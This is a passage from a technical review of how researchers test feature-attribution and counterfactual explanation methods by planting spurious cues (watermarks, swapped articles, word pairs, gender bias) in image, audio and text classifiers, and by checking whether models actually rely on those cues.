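To explain a prediction, Bolaños and colleagues divide the recording into 100-millisecond segments and repeatedly silence random groups of them. They then fit a simpler model that predicts the classifier's output from which segments were silent, and use it to determine each segment's importance. For the coughs, the simpler model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They explained the predictions of two classifiers on the same happy recording with a cough, one trained with the added coughs and one trained on the original recordings. The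 second serves as a control, because a cough could affect any speech classifier, for instance by drowning out a word. The researchers present the comparison as an illustration of how explanations can uncover spurious correlations.

They had chosen this explanation method using a benchmark in which the classifier has to detect or count a known sound, such as the word "little", a dog or a bass drum. Each explanation again gets an area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a random segment inside the sound has a higher importance than one outside it. For "little", every method scored almost 1. Scores for drums were lower, perhaps because the labelled interval included the nearly silent end of each beat. When the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second, the best method came close to 1 for drums too, and the order of the methods stayed the same.

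Faithfulness is more commonly measured by silencing the most important segments and recording how far the output falls. This measure ranked the methods differently. For drums, SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, came first by this measure but last in the comparison with the known positions. The two measures test different things, and Bolaños and colleagues distrust the more common one because it can reward methods for highlighting suppressor variables.

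### Making the cue the only clue

In the work by MIT researchers that MIT News described, the model can't do well without the planted cue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, achieve this by changing the labels as well as the inputs:

1. They keep each original label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise.
2. They add a cue to the input according to the new label, for example a watermark on every picture in the positive class.
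3. They train a classifier on the result and measure its accuracy on test data altered in the same way.
4. If the accuracy is too high to have come from the original features, they measure how much importance the explanation gives to the cue.

Suppose the task is to tell two species of tern apart and *r* is 0.5. A coin toss then decides each picture's label, so the bird no longer provides any information about it. In general, a classifier that ignores the cue can't have an expected accuracy above

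$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r),$$

because it has no way of knowing which labels were flipped. With *r* = 0.8, the limit is 80 percent. A classifier that does better must be using the cue.

It could also have been lucky on a small test set. The probability that a classifier without the cue gets a share *p* or more of *N* test pictures right is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

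Zhou and colleagues had 100 test pictures of each species. With 200 pictures and a limit of 50 percent, the probability of reaching 95 percent accuracy by luck is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

A model can also use the absence of a cue. If all positive pictures have a watermark along the top edge and all negative ones have it along the bottom, a model may call a picture negative because the top edge is empty. An explanation that highlights the empty edge is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every area that any of the cues could have changed, whether or not the picture has a cue there.

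In earlier tests with planted biases, the model could succeed without relying on the bias. In one, by Adebayo and colleagues, all dogs stood in front of a bamboo forest and all birds in front of the sky, and the correct explanation was supposed to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on these pictures and found that it was highly accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone or both. They also pointed out that cutting the dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole, so even the background reveals the animal.

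### Bird photographs

For their image tests, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species from Flickr and grouped the species into pairs that a network often confused. They used five cues: a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, and a watermark with "IMG" and four digits. Each could appear by accident when someone compiles a dataset. They then trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species with a random cue, and set *r* to 0.5.

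Seventy percent of these networks reached a test accuracy above 95 percent, and Zhou and colleagues applied the explanation methods only to those. They tested Grad-CAM, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture), SHAP, and LIME (which hides parts of the picture and fits a linear model to the effects). They scored each method by the share of all importance that fell inside the area of the cue, the same measure as in XAI-TRIS, and expected scores close to 100 percent.

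None of the five methods consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent, but a random heatmap would have scored 40 percent, because the cue areas covered that much of the picture on average. The results also depended on the cue. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction, so they may mislead people about negative predictions in particular.

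Expecting nearly 100 percent may be too strict for some of the cues. A photograph taken at dusk is dark everywhere, so a model looking for a darkened centre would benefit from comparing the centre with the edges. The edges are then suppressor variables, and an explanation that highlights them correctly describes what the model relies on. The same could apply to the blurred border and the shifted colours. Such comparisons should matter much less for a printed watermark, so they are a weaker justification for the low scores there.

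### Beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues ran similar tests on 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labeled positive and with "a" in those labeled negative. The articles were then the only clue to the label, and the networks got more than 97 percent of the test reviews right.

They first examined attention, a part of many language networks that weights each word before combining the words into a representation of the whole text. Some researchers interpret these weights as an explanation. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received an average of 10.3 percent of the attention over 11 training runs.

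In two harder versions, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The other half also used only "a" or only "the", chosen at random.

| Informative half | Attention on informative articles | Their share of words | Attention on uninformative articles | Their share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.9% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Second | 12.0% | 3.8% | 12.6% | 4.1% |

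When the informative articles were in the second half, the uninformative ones received slightly more attention. The results also varied widely between training runs. The first figure in the table has a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, so attention was a fairly good explanation for some networks and useless for others, although all were equally accurate.

This may be partly due to how the network processes text. Before computing attention, it processes the review in both directions and gives each word a representation that includes its context. The representation of the word after "the" can therefore encode that the article was "the", and attention to that word could be an indirect sign that the network used the article. Zhou and colleagues did observe that articles sometimes stood out from their immediate neighbours, but larger variations across the review obscured this, so a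 user who looks for the highest weights would still miss the cue.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those. The classifier can't use a word that the selector left out, but it may not use every word it receives. A selector that picked the whole review would always include the cue, so they measured precision as well as recall and trained the selectors to pick a fixed share of the words. This share was between 7 and 15 percent with the simple cue and between 3 and 9 percent in the harder versions.

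With the simple cue, all but one of the rationale models came close to the best possible precision and recall. The exception tended to select the first few words of the review, whatever they were. In the harder versions, the selectors picked almost only articles, but they missed some informative ones and included uninformative ones, so a reader would conclude that both kinds matter.

### Changing only the labels

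*Data Staining* (Sippy, Bansal and Weld, 2020) changes only the labels of the training reviews, not their text. It picks two words at random and gives every review that contains both the label that was less common among those reviews. For example, if most reviews with "battery" and "charger" are positive, all of them become negative. A model that learns this rule will then make predictable mistakes on ordinary reviews that contain both words.

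Before explaining a model, Sippy and colleagues check whether it has learned the rule. Its predictions must agree with the rule on at least 90 percent of the test reviews that contain both words, and the average agreement was 95 percent. They explain its predictions only for test reviews whose label the rule reverses. The rest of such a review usually points to the original label, so a prediction that follows the rule probably depends on the two words. The score is recall, the fraction of the two planted words that appear in the explanation's top *b* words, where *b* is the maximum number of words it may list.

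The researchers used sets of film, phone and book reviews, the largest containing 555,317 reviews. They trained five kinds of classifier on each set and repeated the procedure five times with different words. Two of the classifiers, logistic regression and decision trees, are simple enough that anyone can see which words they use. Reading the words directly from these models gave perfect recall every time, so the simple models had learned the intended rule. This makes it more plausible that the opaque models had learned it too.

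The test compared LIME and SHAP with a greedy method that removes words one by one, starting with the one that changes the output most. The greedy method was the best or among the best on most of the opaque models. On decision trees, it was consistently worse than the others, and SHAP was consistently weak on one kind of tree ensemble. A different method could therefore have come out best if the test had used only one type of model.

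The greedy method removes words one at a time, so Sippy and colleagues were surprised that it succeeded on a rule that depends on a combination of words. But their rule requires both words, so removing either one breaks it. A rule that required either word would be much harder, because removing one word from a review with both would change nothing, and the greedy method might overlook the pair. The ranking of the methods could therefore depend on whether the planted rule requires both words or just one.

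The test can also penalize a correct explanation. If two words always occur together, the rule may use one while the model learns the other, and an explanation that correctly names the model's word loses points. Sippy and colleagues reply that this affects all methods equally on average, so repeating the test with many random words gives a fair comparison. If two methods each name either word with equal probability, the chance that the first misses while the second succeeds is 25 percent, and the chance that this happens in all *n* runs is $(1/4)^n$.

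This addresses the objection that the test is unfair, but repeating the test can't recover the lost information. A faithful method always identifies the twin that the model uses, which is the planted one in half the runs, so its recall is 50 percent. A method that picks one of the twins at random also gets 50 percent. These datasets had no perfect twins, as the highest correlation between two words was 0.62, but weaker correlations can still narrow the gap between a good method and a bad one.

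### Varying the strength of the bias

Planting a bias in the training data shows whether an explanation method reports it, and varying the bias's strength can also show whether the explanations change with the model. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* varied the bias by training five networks on pictures of doctors and nurses, in mixtures ranging from only male doctors and female nurses to the reverse. It then examined 50 Grad-CAM maps for each combination of gender and occupation, or 200 per network, and counted a map as showing bias if it highlighted the face, the head, the hair or headwear typical of one gender.

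They also tested TCAV, which needs a set of example pictures for each concept, here men and women. It reports the share of test pictures whose score for a class would rise if their internal representation in the network moved slightly towards the concept. The last column below is the difference between the results for men and women, averaged over the two occupations.

| Doctors in the training data (nurses the reverse) | Accuracy gap between groups | Grad-CAM maps showing bias | TCAV difference |
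|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 19.4 | 19% | 44.0 |
| Three men to one woman | 3.7 | 20% | 37.5 |
| Equal numbers | 2.0 | 16% | 6.5 |
| One man to three women | 9.2 | 18% | 32.5 |
| All women | 25.9 | 19% | 34.5 |

Grad-CAM hardly responded to the mixture. The balanced network had the fewest maps showing bias, but its difference from the most biased network was only 3 percentage points, less than the standard error of that difference (about 4 points). Someone with only the all-women network would see bias in 19 percent of the maps and might take this as a discovery, without knowing that a balanced network produces nearly as many.

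TCAV clearly separated the balanced network from the others, but it didn't show how biased they were. The network trained on three male doctors to each female one had a small accuracy gap but the second-highest TCAV difference. This mismatch may not be entirely due to TCAV, because the accuracy gap measures reliance on gender only indirectly. A network could use gender in most of its predictions and still get them right.

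A third measure followed the accuracy gap better. It compares groups by the share of their bias-showing maps that accompanied a wrong prediction. The result rose from 10.8 for the balanced network to 59.6 and 39.3 for the two extreme ones. However, calculating it requires the network's errors and the gender of the people in the pictures, and anyone with that information could calculate the accuracy gap directly, without the maps.

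One way Zhou and colleagues varied the bias was to follow each of their bird networks through training. As a network's accuracy rises during training, its reliance on the cue must rise too. Only SHAP with the watermark showed a clear and consistent increase in the cue's importance. The trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and cue.

They also raised *r* from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes the birds themselves more and more informative. To find out how much importance the cue should get, they treated the cue and the rest of the picture as two players and calculated Shapley values for their contributions to accuracy. For a perfect classifier, accuracy is 50 percent with neither, 100 percent with the cue or with both, and at most *r* with the rest of the picture alone. The share due to the cue is then at least

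$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\big]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r,$$

which falls from 100 percent at *r* = 0.5 to 50 percent at *r* = 1. SHAP followed the decline when the cue was a watermark. Plain gradients also followed it, but only for pictures that had the watermark, and for the other cues neither method showed the trend.

Zhou and colleagues find it concerning that many of the methods are inconsistent with these values. The inconsistency is most serious near *r* = 0.5, where the networks had to use the cue. At *r* = 1, a network can recognise every bird while ignoring the cue, but the formula would still give the cue at least half the credit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from applying the Shapley calculation mechanically, and leave open whether it is reasonable. A heatmap below the expected range at *r* = 1 may therefore correctly describe a network that ignores the watermark.

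Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, extended to images the approach that Pezeshkpour and colleagues had used on text. Their method looks for the cause of a prediction in the training pictures. It first calculates how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on the test picture, and does the same for each training picture. The score of a training picture is the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

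$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big).$$

A score near 1 means training on this picture also improves the prediction for the test picture, and a negative score means training on it worsens the prediction. The method then measures how much *S* would change with a small change in each pixel of the training picture, and shows the result as a heatmap.

In one test, a network was trained to tell sheep from cows, with a red square added to the corner of training pictures with sheep. The network learned to rely on the square, and it often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. A new method retrieved a training picture of a sheep with the square, and its heatmap highlighted the square.

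Bacha and George consider Grad-CAM's failure unsurprising because the test picture had no red square to highlight. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, however, Grad-CAM could have passed by highlighting the empty corner, since the missing square was the likely reason for the answer "cow". Even then, a user would see a highlighted patch of grass and would have trouble guessing what was missing, which the training pictures show directly.

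In a larger test with dogs, ships and cars, Bacha and George added a coloured square to between 0 and 100 percent of the dog training pictures, in 17 settings. To measure the networks' reliance on the square separately, they added it to test pictures of ships. As the share of dogs with the square grew, the networks mistook more of these ships for dogs. The networks still recognised dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one.

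The explanations showed the same trend. For each setting, the researchers took five of the altered ship pictures and found the ten training pictures that most opposed the correct answer for each. The larger the share of dogs with the square, the larger the share of the most important pixels that lay inside it. A faithful method should produce this pattern, and the errors on ships confirm that the networks' reliance on the square changed too. But a larger share of altered dogs also makes it more likely that the ten retrieved pictures contain a square at all, and the explanations may highlight a conspicuous square for reasons other than the network's reliance on it. A control in which equal shares of dogs, ships and cars had the square would separate these effects from reliance.

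### Hits that come from the method's own habits

Such a control matters because attribution methods can have their own biases towards certain words or positions, as *Explanation Bias is a Product* points out. The rationale model that selected the opening words of beer reviews had such a bias, and it still picked out some of the planted articles because articles are common everywhere.

A method that always ranks the first word highest would have a recall of 100 percent if the tester put the cue at the start of every sentence, but only 5 percent if the cue were placed at random in sentences of 20 words. Random placement therefore exposes a preference for certain positions, and choosing the planted words at random, as in *Data Staining*, exposes a preference for certain words. Bolaños and colleagues placed their coughs at random, and the watermarks on the bird pictures varied in position within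 a fixed rectangle.

Placing the cue at random does not correct for an explanation method's preference for conspicuous features. A method that highlights sharp edges will highlight a watermark wherever it is. The tester needs a control model trained on images that contain the same cue but with no link between the cue and the label, as in the cat and dog experiment by Clark and colleagues.

### Whether planted biases are too easy

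A watermark or a fixed pair of words may be simpler and more visible than most natural biases, so a method that finds a red square may still miss a tendency to judge people by their posture. Some of this simplicity is deliberate. Sippy and colleagues chose rules based on the mere presence of words so that a model would be less likely to find an even simpler rule. They warn that their ranking of methods may not hold for images or medical data. Idahl and colleagues accept that a model will adopt a cue only if it is superficial or highly productive, but their "movie" example shows that the cue need not look artificial.

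To test the effect of visibility directly, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 more networks with five levels of each cue, such as watermarks with letters from 7 to 15 pixels high, and kept the area of the cue the same. SHAP gave larger watermarks more importance, but the other combinations of method and cue showed no consistent trend. The watermark result supports the critics, because a tester who used only large watermarks would overrate SHAP, and people need explanations most for cues they can't easily see. The selection of networks may add to the problem, because the main test excluded the 30 percent of networks that did not exceed 95 percent accuracy, and faint cues may have been more common among them.

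The main argument for testing with planted cues is that so many methods fail to find even these. Zhou and colleagues call their tests "unit tests", after the small checks that software must pass before anyone relies on it. Before every real investigation, they recommend training a model that must use a known feature and checking whether the planned explanation method finds it. Failure is a good reason to distrust the method for similar cues, but success is weaker evidence because the method may still miss subtler ones.

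Even a method's failure on this test may not fully predict failure on an ordinary classifier. At *r* = 0.5, the network has exactly one useful cue and the rest of the image is noise, whereas an ordinary classifier combines many cues, so an explanation method might work better on one than on the other. Raising *r* makes the task more realistic but weakens the proof that the model relies on the planted cue.

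Zhou and colleagues suggest making the cues more realistic by using generative models to repaint part of a picture or replace words in a sentence. Their proof would still apply, because it depends on the random labels and not on what the cue looks like. If a repainted detail were too subtle for the network to learn, the network's accuracy would stay near 50 percent, and the tester would know not to count it as a miss if the explanation failed to highlight that detail.

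## Checking whether the model uses the bias

When labels are random, high accuracy proves that a model uses the planted cue. In most datasets accuracy can't prove this, so a tester has to measure the model's reliance on the bias separately. Researchers have done this by comparing a model's accuracy across groups, by editing its inputs, and by trying to remove the bias and seeing what changes.

### Counterfactual portraits

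Progressive Exaggeration, a method by Singla and colleagues (2020), explains a classifier with a generator that redraws a portrait to raise or lower the classifier's output by a chosen amount. Their test used two smile classifiers trained on CelebA. One was trained on smiling men and unsmiling women, so gender predicted the label, and the other was trained on data without this bias. A separate network classified the gender of each redrawn portrait. Singla and colleagues preferred the explainer that changed people's gender most often for the biased classifier and least often for the unbiased one.

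Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, repeated the test with their own method, DiVE, and objected that this criterion assumes the biased classifier always relies on gender, which training does not guarantee. If a classifier had learned only half of the bias, an explainer that changed the gender in every portrait would overstate the bias and still rank first.

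DiVE compresses a portrait into 128 numbers, which a decoder can turn back into a picture. It searches for small changes to these numbers that make the classifier reverse its prediction on the decoded picture. Penalties keep the new portrait close to the original and make multiple explanations of the same portrait differ. The table gives the share of redrawn portraits in which the gender changed. xGEM+ combines an older method with DiVE's image generator.

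| Classifier | Target | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Smiling | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Biased | Not smiling | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Unbiased | Smiling | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Unbiased | Not smiling | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Rodríguez and colleagues calculated the measured bias from the classifier's accuracy on men and on women, without using the redrawn portraits:

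$$b = |\mathrm{acc}_{\text{men}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{women}}|.$$

They did this separately for people who were smiling and people who were not. A classifier that recognised 95 percent of smiling men but only 20 percent of smiling women would have a measured bias of 0.75. Their appendix describes averaging the two differences, but the table lists a separate value for each target.

They propose preferring the explainer whose value is closest to the measured bias. Both criteria pick the same winners in this experiment, because every explainer's value was below the measured bias for the biased classifier and above it for the unbiased one. If the biased classifier's measured bias were 0.20, for example, the criteria would disagree on the "smiling" target. Singla and colleagues' criterion would still favour xGEM+, but DiVE's value of 0.22 would be closer to the measured bias.

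xGEM+ also often changes the gender when explaining the unbiased classifier, where there is no good reason to do so. Subtracting the unbiased classifier's values from the biased classifier's and averaging over the two targets gives 0.16 for Progressive Exaggeration, 0.17 for xGEM+ and 0.205 for DiVE. DiVE therefore responded most to the difference between the classifiers.

The measured bias is a difference in accuracy, while the explainers' values count changes of gender. The two need not agree even for a perfect explainer, so 0.29/0.75 does not mean that xGEM+ recovered 39 percent of the bias. Suppose a classifier uses both the mouth and the gender, and misses faint smiles on women. Its accuracy gap may be large, yet an explainer could reverse every prediction by strengthening the smile without changing the gender, and each of those portraits would be a correct explanation.

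A large accuracy gap may come from reliance on lipstick rather than on gender itself, because men and women in CelebA also differ in make-up and hairstyle. A gap could also arise if smiles were harder to recognise on women, but the unbiased classifier's gaps of 0.04 and 0.00 make this unlikely.

The image generator can introduce the association itself, as with DEXTER and UNBOX. This is a particular risk for Progressive Exaggeration, which trains its generator on the same data as the classifier. DiVE's generator was not trained on the biased data, so its gender changes are better evidence about the classifier.

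Rodríguez and colleagues also designed a benchmark that checks the model as part of the scoring. They call an explanation trivial if it changes only the attribute that the classifier is meant to recognise, such as adding a smile to explain a smile classifier. A counterfactual succeeds if the classifier changes its prediction but the oracle still assigns the original class. If the oracle is right, the classifier must have reacted to something other than the intended attribute. For a classifier of young and old faces, 5 percent of Progressive Exaggeration's counterfactuals were non-trivial, compared with 44 percent of DiVE's. The figure was 51 percent for a version of DiVE that leaves the most influential groups of numbers unchanged in some of its explanations.

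The results depend heavily on the oracle. In a separate evaluation with 20 people and portraits chosen for all 40 CelebA attributes, the correlation between human judgements and the oracle's was only 0.17 to 0.37. When people, rather than the oracle, decided whether the attribute was still present, 38.4 percent of counterfactuals from xGEM+ were non-trivial, compared with 41.9 percent from the best version of DiVE. Much of the large difference between methods may therefore come from the oracle.

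### Association, counterexamples and edits

For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes between a bias being present in the data and a model using it. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns that might predict the label. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any example, so a program can find every example that contains the pattern. From 5,000 MNLI examples, the language model proposed 625 patterns. Ten remained after the researchers removed duplicates, faulty code and patterns with little connection to a label.

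Each pattern then has to pass three tests:

1. **Association in the data.** The pattern must occur with a label more often than chance would explain, in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of the label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent, must be at least 1.5.
2. **Behaviour on counterexamples.** Among examples whose correct label is a different one, the model must predict the associated label more often when the pattern is present than when it is absent.
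3. **Response to edits.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The model's probability for the associated label must fall by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

Writing $x$ for an example, $x'$ for its edited version and $y$ for the associated label, the edit test measures the average of

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x).$$

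The researchers trained two language models, BERT and the similar but more thoroughly pretrained RoBERTa, on MNLI and tested both. All ten patterns passed the counterexample test on both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These results were the same in three training runs.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Fall, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
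| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half of the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| High overlap relative to all words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | Yes | Yes |
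| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There" or "is" in the premise, "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And" or "but" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | Yes | No |
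| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | No | No |

The falls appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT used.

Suppose someone tests an explanation method on these models, using the ten patterns as the list of known biases. If the edit test is right, a perfect method would have a recall of 90 percent on BERT and 60 percent on RoBERTa, while a method that just repeated the list would get 100 percent on both. The perfect method would seem to work much worse on RoBERTa only because RoBERTa uses fewer of the patterns.

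The tester could not have told from the odds ratios which patterns a model would ignore. The pattern with the highest odds ratio is the only one that neither model was confirmed to use, and both models use the pattern with the lowest. A pattern's frequency seems to matter more. The six patterns that RoBERTa uses each occur in at least 6.4 percent of the examples with the associated label, and the other four each occur in at most 4.2 percent. RoBERTa may have ignored the rare patterns because they helped with so few examples.

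Rare patterns also leave fewer examples to edit, so the test is more likely to miss them. This matters most for the last pattern in the table. Its average fall of 7.4 points is larger than two of the significant falls, but with 27 pairs it did not reach significance. Ravuru and Srivastava put the power of this test at 0.34, so it would detect an effect of the observed size about one time in three. That figure fits a significance threshold of 0.05, but they used 0.01, which would reduce the power to about 0.15. They consider the result consistent with a model that does not use the pattern, but it is also consistent with one that does.

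The evidence on RoBERTa is better, because the same edited pairs revealed reliance in BERT for three of the patterns, while RoBERTa's response to one of those patterns was close to zero. This supports their more general point that a strong association in the data does not establish that the model uses it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) makes a related point in its title about classifiers that see only the hypothesis.

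RoBERTa's results also show why the counterexample test is not enough. RoBERTa over-predicted "contradiction" on counterexamples for each of the six contradiction patterns, but the edits confirmed only two of the patterns. Pairs with "no" in the hypothesis may resemble contradictions in other ways, or may be harder to classify. DiVE's accuracy gap is the same kind of evidence, because it also compares different examples instead of two versions of one example.

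The share of biases that a model uses also depends on how finely the list divides them. Three of the ten patterns are versions of word overlap, six involve negation or absolute words, and one concerns length. If the list had only these three groups, RoBERTa would use all three, and the apparent difference from BERT would disappear. An explanation that named overlap, negation and length would then cover the whole list for both models.

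### What the edits change

When a language model edits a sentence, it usually changes more than the intended feature. To remove the first pattern in the table, GPT-4o has to rewrite a pair until the two sentences share at most two words, including words such as "the". The result may be an unusual paraphrase, and even a model that judges by meaning could become less certain that the premise entails it. Some of the 15-point fall may come from the difficulty of the new sentence. An equally extensive rewrite that keeps the overlap would be a useful control.

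The edit can also change the correct label. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked every edit for this, and a person then reviewed 100 of the edits it accepted. The original label was still correct for 49 of 50 online comments but only 45 of 50 MNLI pairs. The five MNLI failures were borderline cases that the edit had moved towards "neutral", for instance by changing "never" to "rarely".

Such errors can look like reliance on the pattern. Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 for the original pairs and 0.1 for pairs that have become neutral. If one edit in ten changes the label, the average probability falls by 8 points even if the model ignores the pattern, which is as large as several of the confirmed effects. The real error is probably smaller because the failures were borderline. RoBERTa was tested on the same edits, and its falls of less than 3 points for three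 contradiction patterns suggest that label changes had little effect there.

When several patterns occur in the same example, the editor usually removes them together. This helps when biases overlap, because one cue can sustain the prediction after another is removed. But it may also credit a single pattern with the effect of all of them. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured fall is only an upper limit on each pattern's own contribution.

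Their tests on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, show the difference. Under joint removal, the edits confirmed all ten patterns for both models. One of these patterns was the use of interjections. Removing them along with other patterns lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 24 points. When the editor had to remove only the interjections and preserve the other patterns, the change in BERT's probability was no longer significant.

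The results on film reviews should be read with even more caution. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in each of SST-2 and IMDB, nearly all of them lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible". The patterns were strongly associated with the labels, with average odds ratios of about 5, but the edits confirmed none of those that could be tested, five on SST-2 and eight on IMDB. On average, the edits lowered the probability by only 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 points on IMDB.

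A perfect method would therefore have a recall of zero on these lists, and any positive score would come from false reports. But BERT may still use words of praise. An edit that removes "superb" from a positive review has to keep the review positive, which it could do by substituting "splendid". The output would then stay the same even if the model relied heavily on praise. IMDB reviews also average 231 words, so the rest of the review can usually make up for the loss of a single word.

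An attribution method that highlights "superb" may be correct if the tester deletes the word, but wrong if the tester replaces it with a synonym. Deletion measures whether the word contributes to the output, whereas replacement measures whether the output depends on that particular word rather than its meaning. The tester has to decide which of these counts as reliance before calling a report false.

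Ravuru and Srivastava expected the result, because reviews use words of praise and blame to express the sentiment that the model is supposed to detect. The same reasoning should apply to insults and toxicity, yet derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect of all the patterns on CivilComments, at 67 points for BERT. This may be because insults are harder to replace with equally toxic words, or because the edits to insults often removed other patterns at the same time. Relying on insults is not a fault in a classifier of toxic comments, so people still have to decide whether a model should use a pattern that the edit test shows it uses.

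### Which shortcuts a model learns

A model may rely much more on one bias than on another that is equally strong in the data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained the same type of image network on several tasks with a 98 percent correlation between the label and an irrelevant cue. Each training set had only 800 pictures, and the two combinations of label and cue that contradicted the bias had just eight pictures each.

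| Task | Irrelevant cue | Average accuracy of the four groups | Accuracy of the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smile | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour typical of a hospital | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 38.2% |

A model that used only the cue would be right about all the pictures that fit the bias and wrong about all the others, so its average over the four groups would be 50 percent. The first two networks came very close to this. The blond hair network did much better than the other two on pictures that contradicted the bias, so it must have relied considerably on the hair or something else connected with it.

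Delzer and Bender attribute the difference to the complexity of the cue. Networks tend to rely on simple features, and recognising gender means combining several details, none of which is decisive. This is plausible, but the tasks differed as well as the cues. Hair colour may be easier to learn than a smile or signs of cancer, so a network would gain less from a shortcut. In the CelebA classifier by Zhang and colleagues, gender was easier to recognise than blond hair, though that network was trained on far more pictures. To separate the two explanations, a tester could plant the watermark in the hair task and the gender bias in the smile task.

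The number of exceptions to a bias may matter as well as their share. In the FLAC tests, a network trained on coloured digits mostly learned the shapes despite a 99 percent correlation with colour. The networks with 800 pictures could memorise the few exceptions. The square network classified every training picture correctly, including those that contradicted the bias, but got only 1.8 percent right in the worst group of new pictures. A check on the training pictures would therefore have found no reliance on the bias. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their counterexample test on training data, so it could have missed biases for this reason, although all ten of their patterns passed.

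Delzer and Bender also created versions in which the cue's presence is much more informative than its absence. Half of the pictures in class A have the cue, compared with 2 percent in class B. If the classes are equally large, 96 percent of the pictures with the cue belong to class A, as do 34 percent of those without it. A model can then learn that the cue indicates class A without learning much from its absence.

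*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) describes graph networks with a similar asymmetry. They output one class by default and never use that class's pattern. Removing a pattern from a graph can show that the model does not use it. If the output stays the same, and no other cue has taken over, the pattern does not belong in the answer key for that model.

A failed explanation is easier to interpret when the tester knows that the model relies on the cue. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, a method that groups similar heatmaps to reveal a model's different strategies, to sort pictures by whether they had the cue. For four of their nine datasets, they could not obtain usable groups, even though they already knew what to look for. One of the four was the hospital task in the table, where the network relied so heavily on colour that SpRAy was almost certainly at fault. SpRAy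 also failed on gender in the hair task, but that model used the cue less, so its strategies may have been harder to separate.

### Removing the bias

Another way to check an explanation is to remove the model's access to whatever the explanation names. If the model relies on it, accuracy should rise on examples that contradict the bias and may fall on those that fit it.

Marks and colleagues tested their method SHIFT in this way in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a language model's internal activity into many "latents", each of which ideally corresponds to something a person can recognise. It proceeds in four steps:

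1. It finds the latents that most affect a classifier's accuracy.
2. A person inspects them and marks those that are irrelevant to the task.
3. It switches off the marked latents.
4. Optionally, the classifier is trained again without them.

The test used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The classifier had to tell nurses from professors, and gender perfectly predicted the profession in its training data. It was 63 percent accurate on balanced test data, compared with 93 percent for a classifier trained on balanced data. After SHIFT and further training, the biased classifier also reached 93 percent.

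The improvement confirms that the classifier had relied on gender and that the latents gave access to it. But a replication showed that the task could be done with almost no explanation of the model's internal processing.

| Change | Accuracy | Accuracy of the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off all 55 marked latents | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Switch off only the 10 at the word-embedding stage | 85.6% | 72.3% |
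| Switch off only the other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words and train a new classifier | 93.7% | 89.2% |

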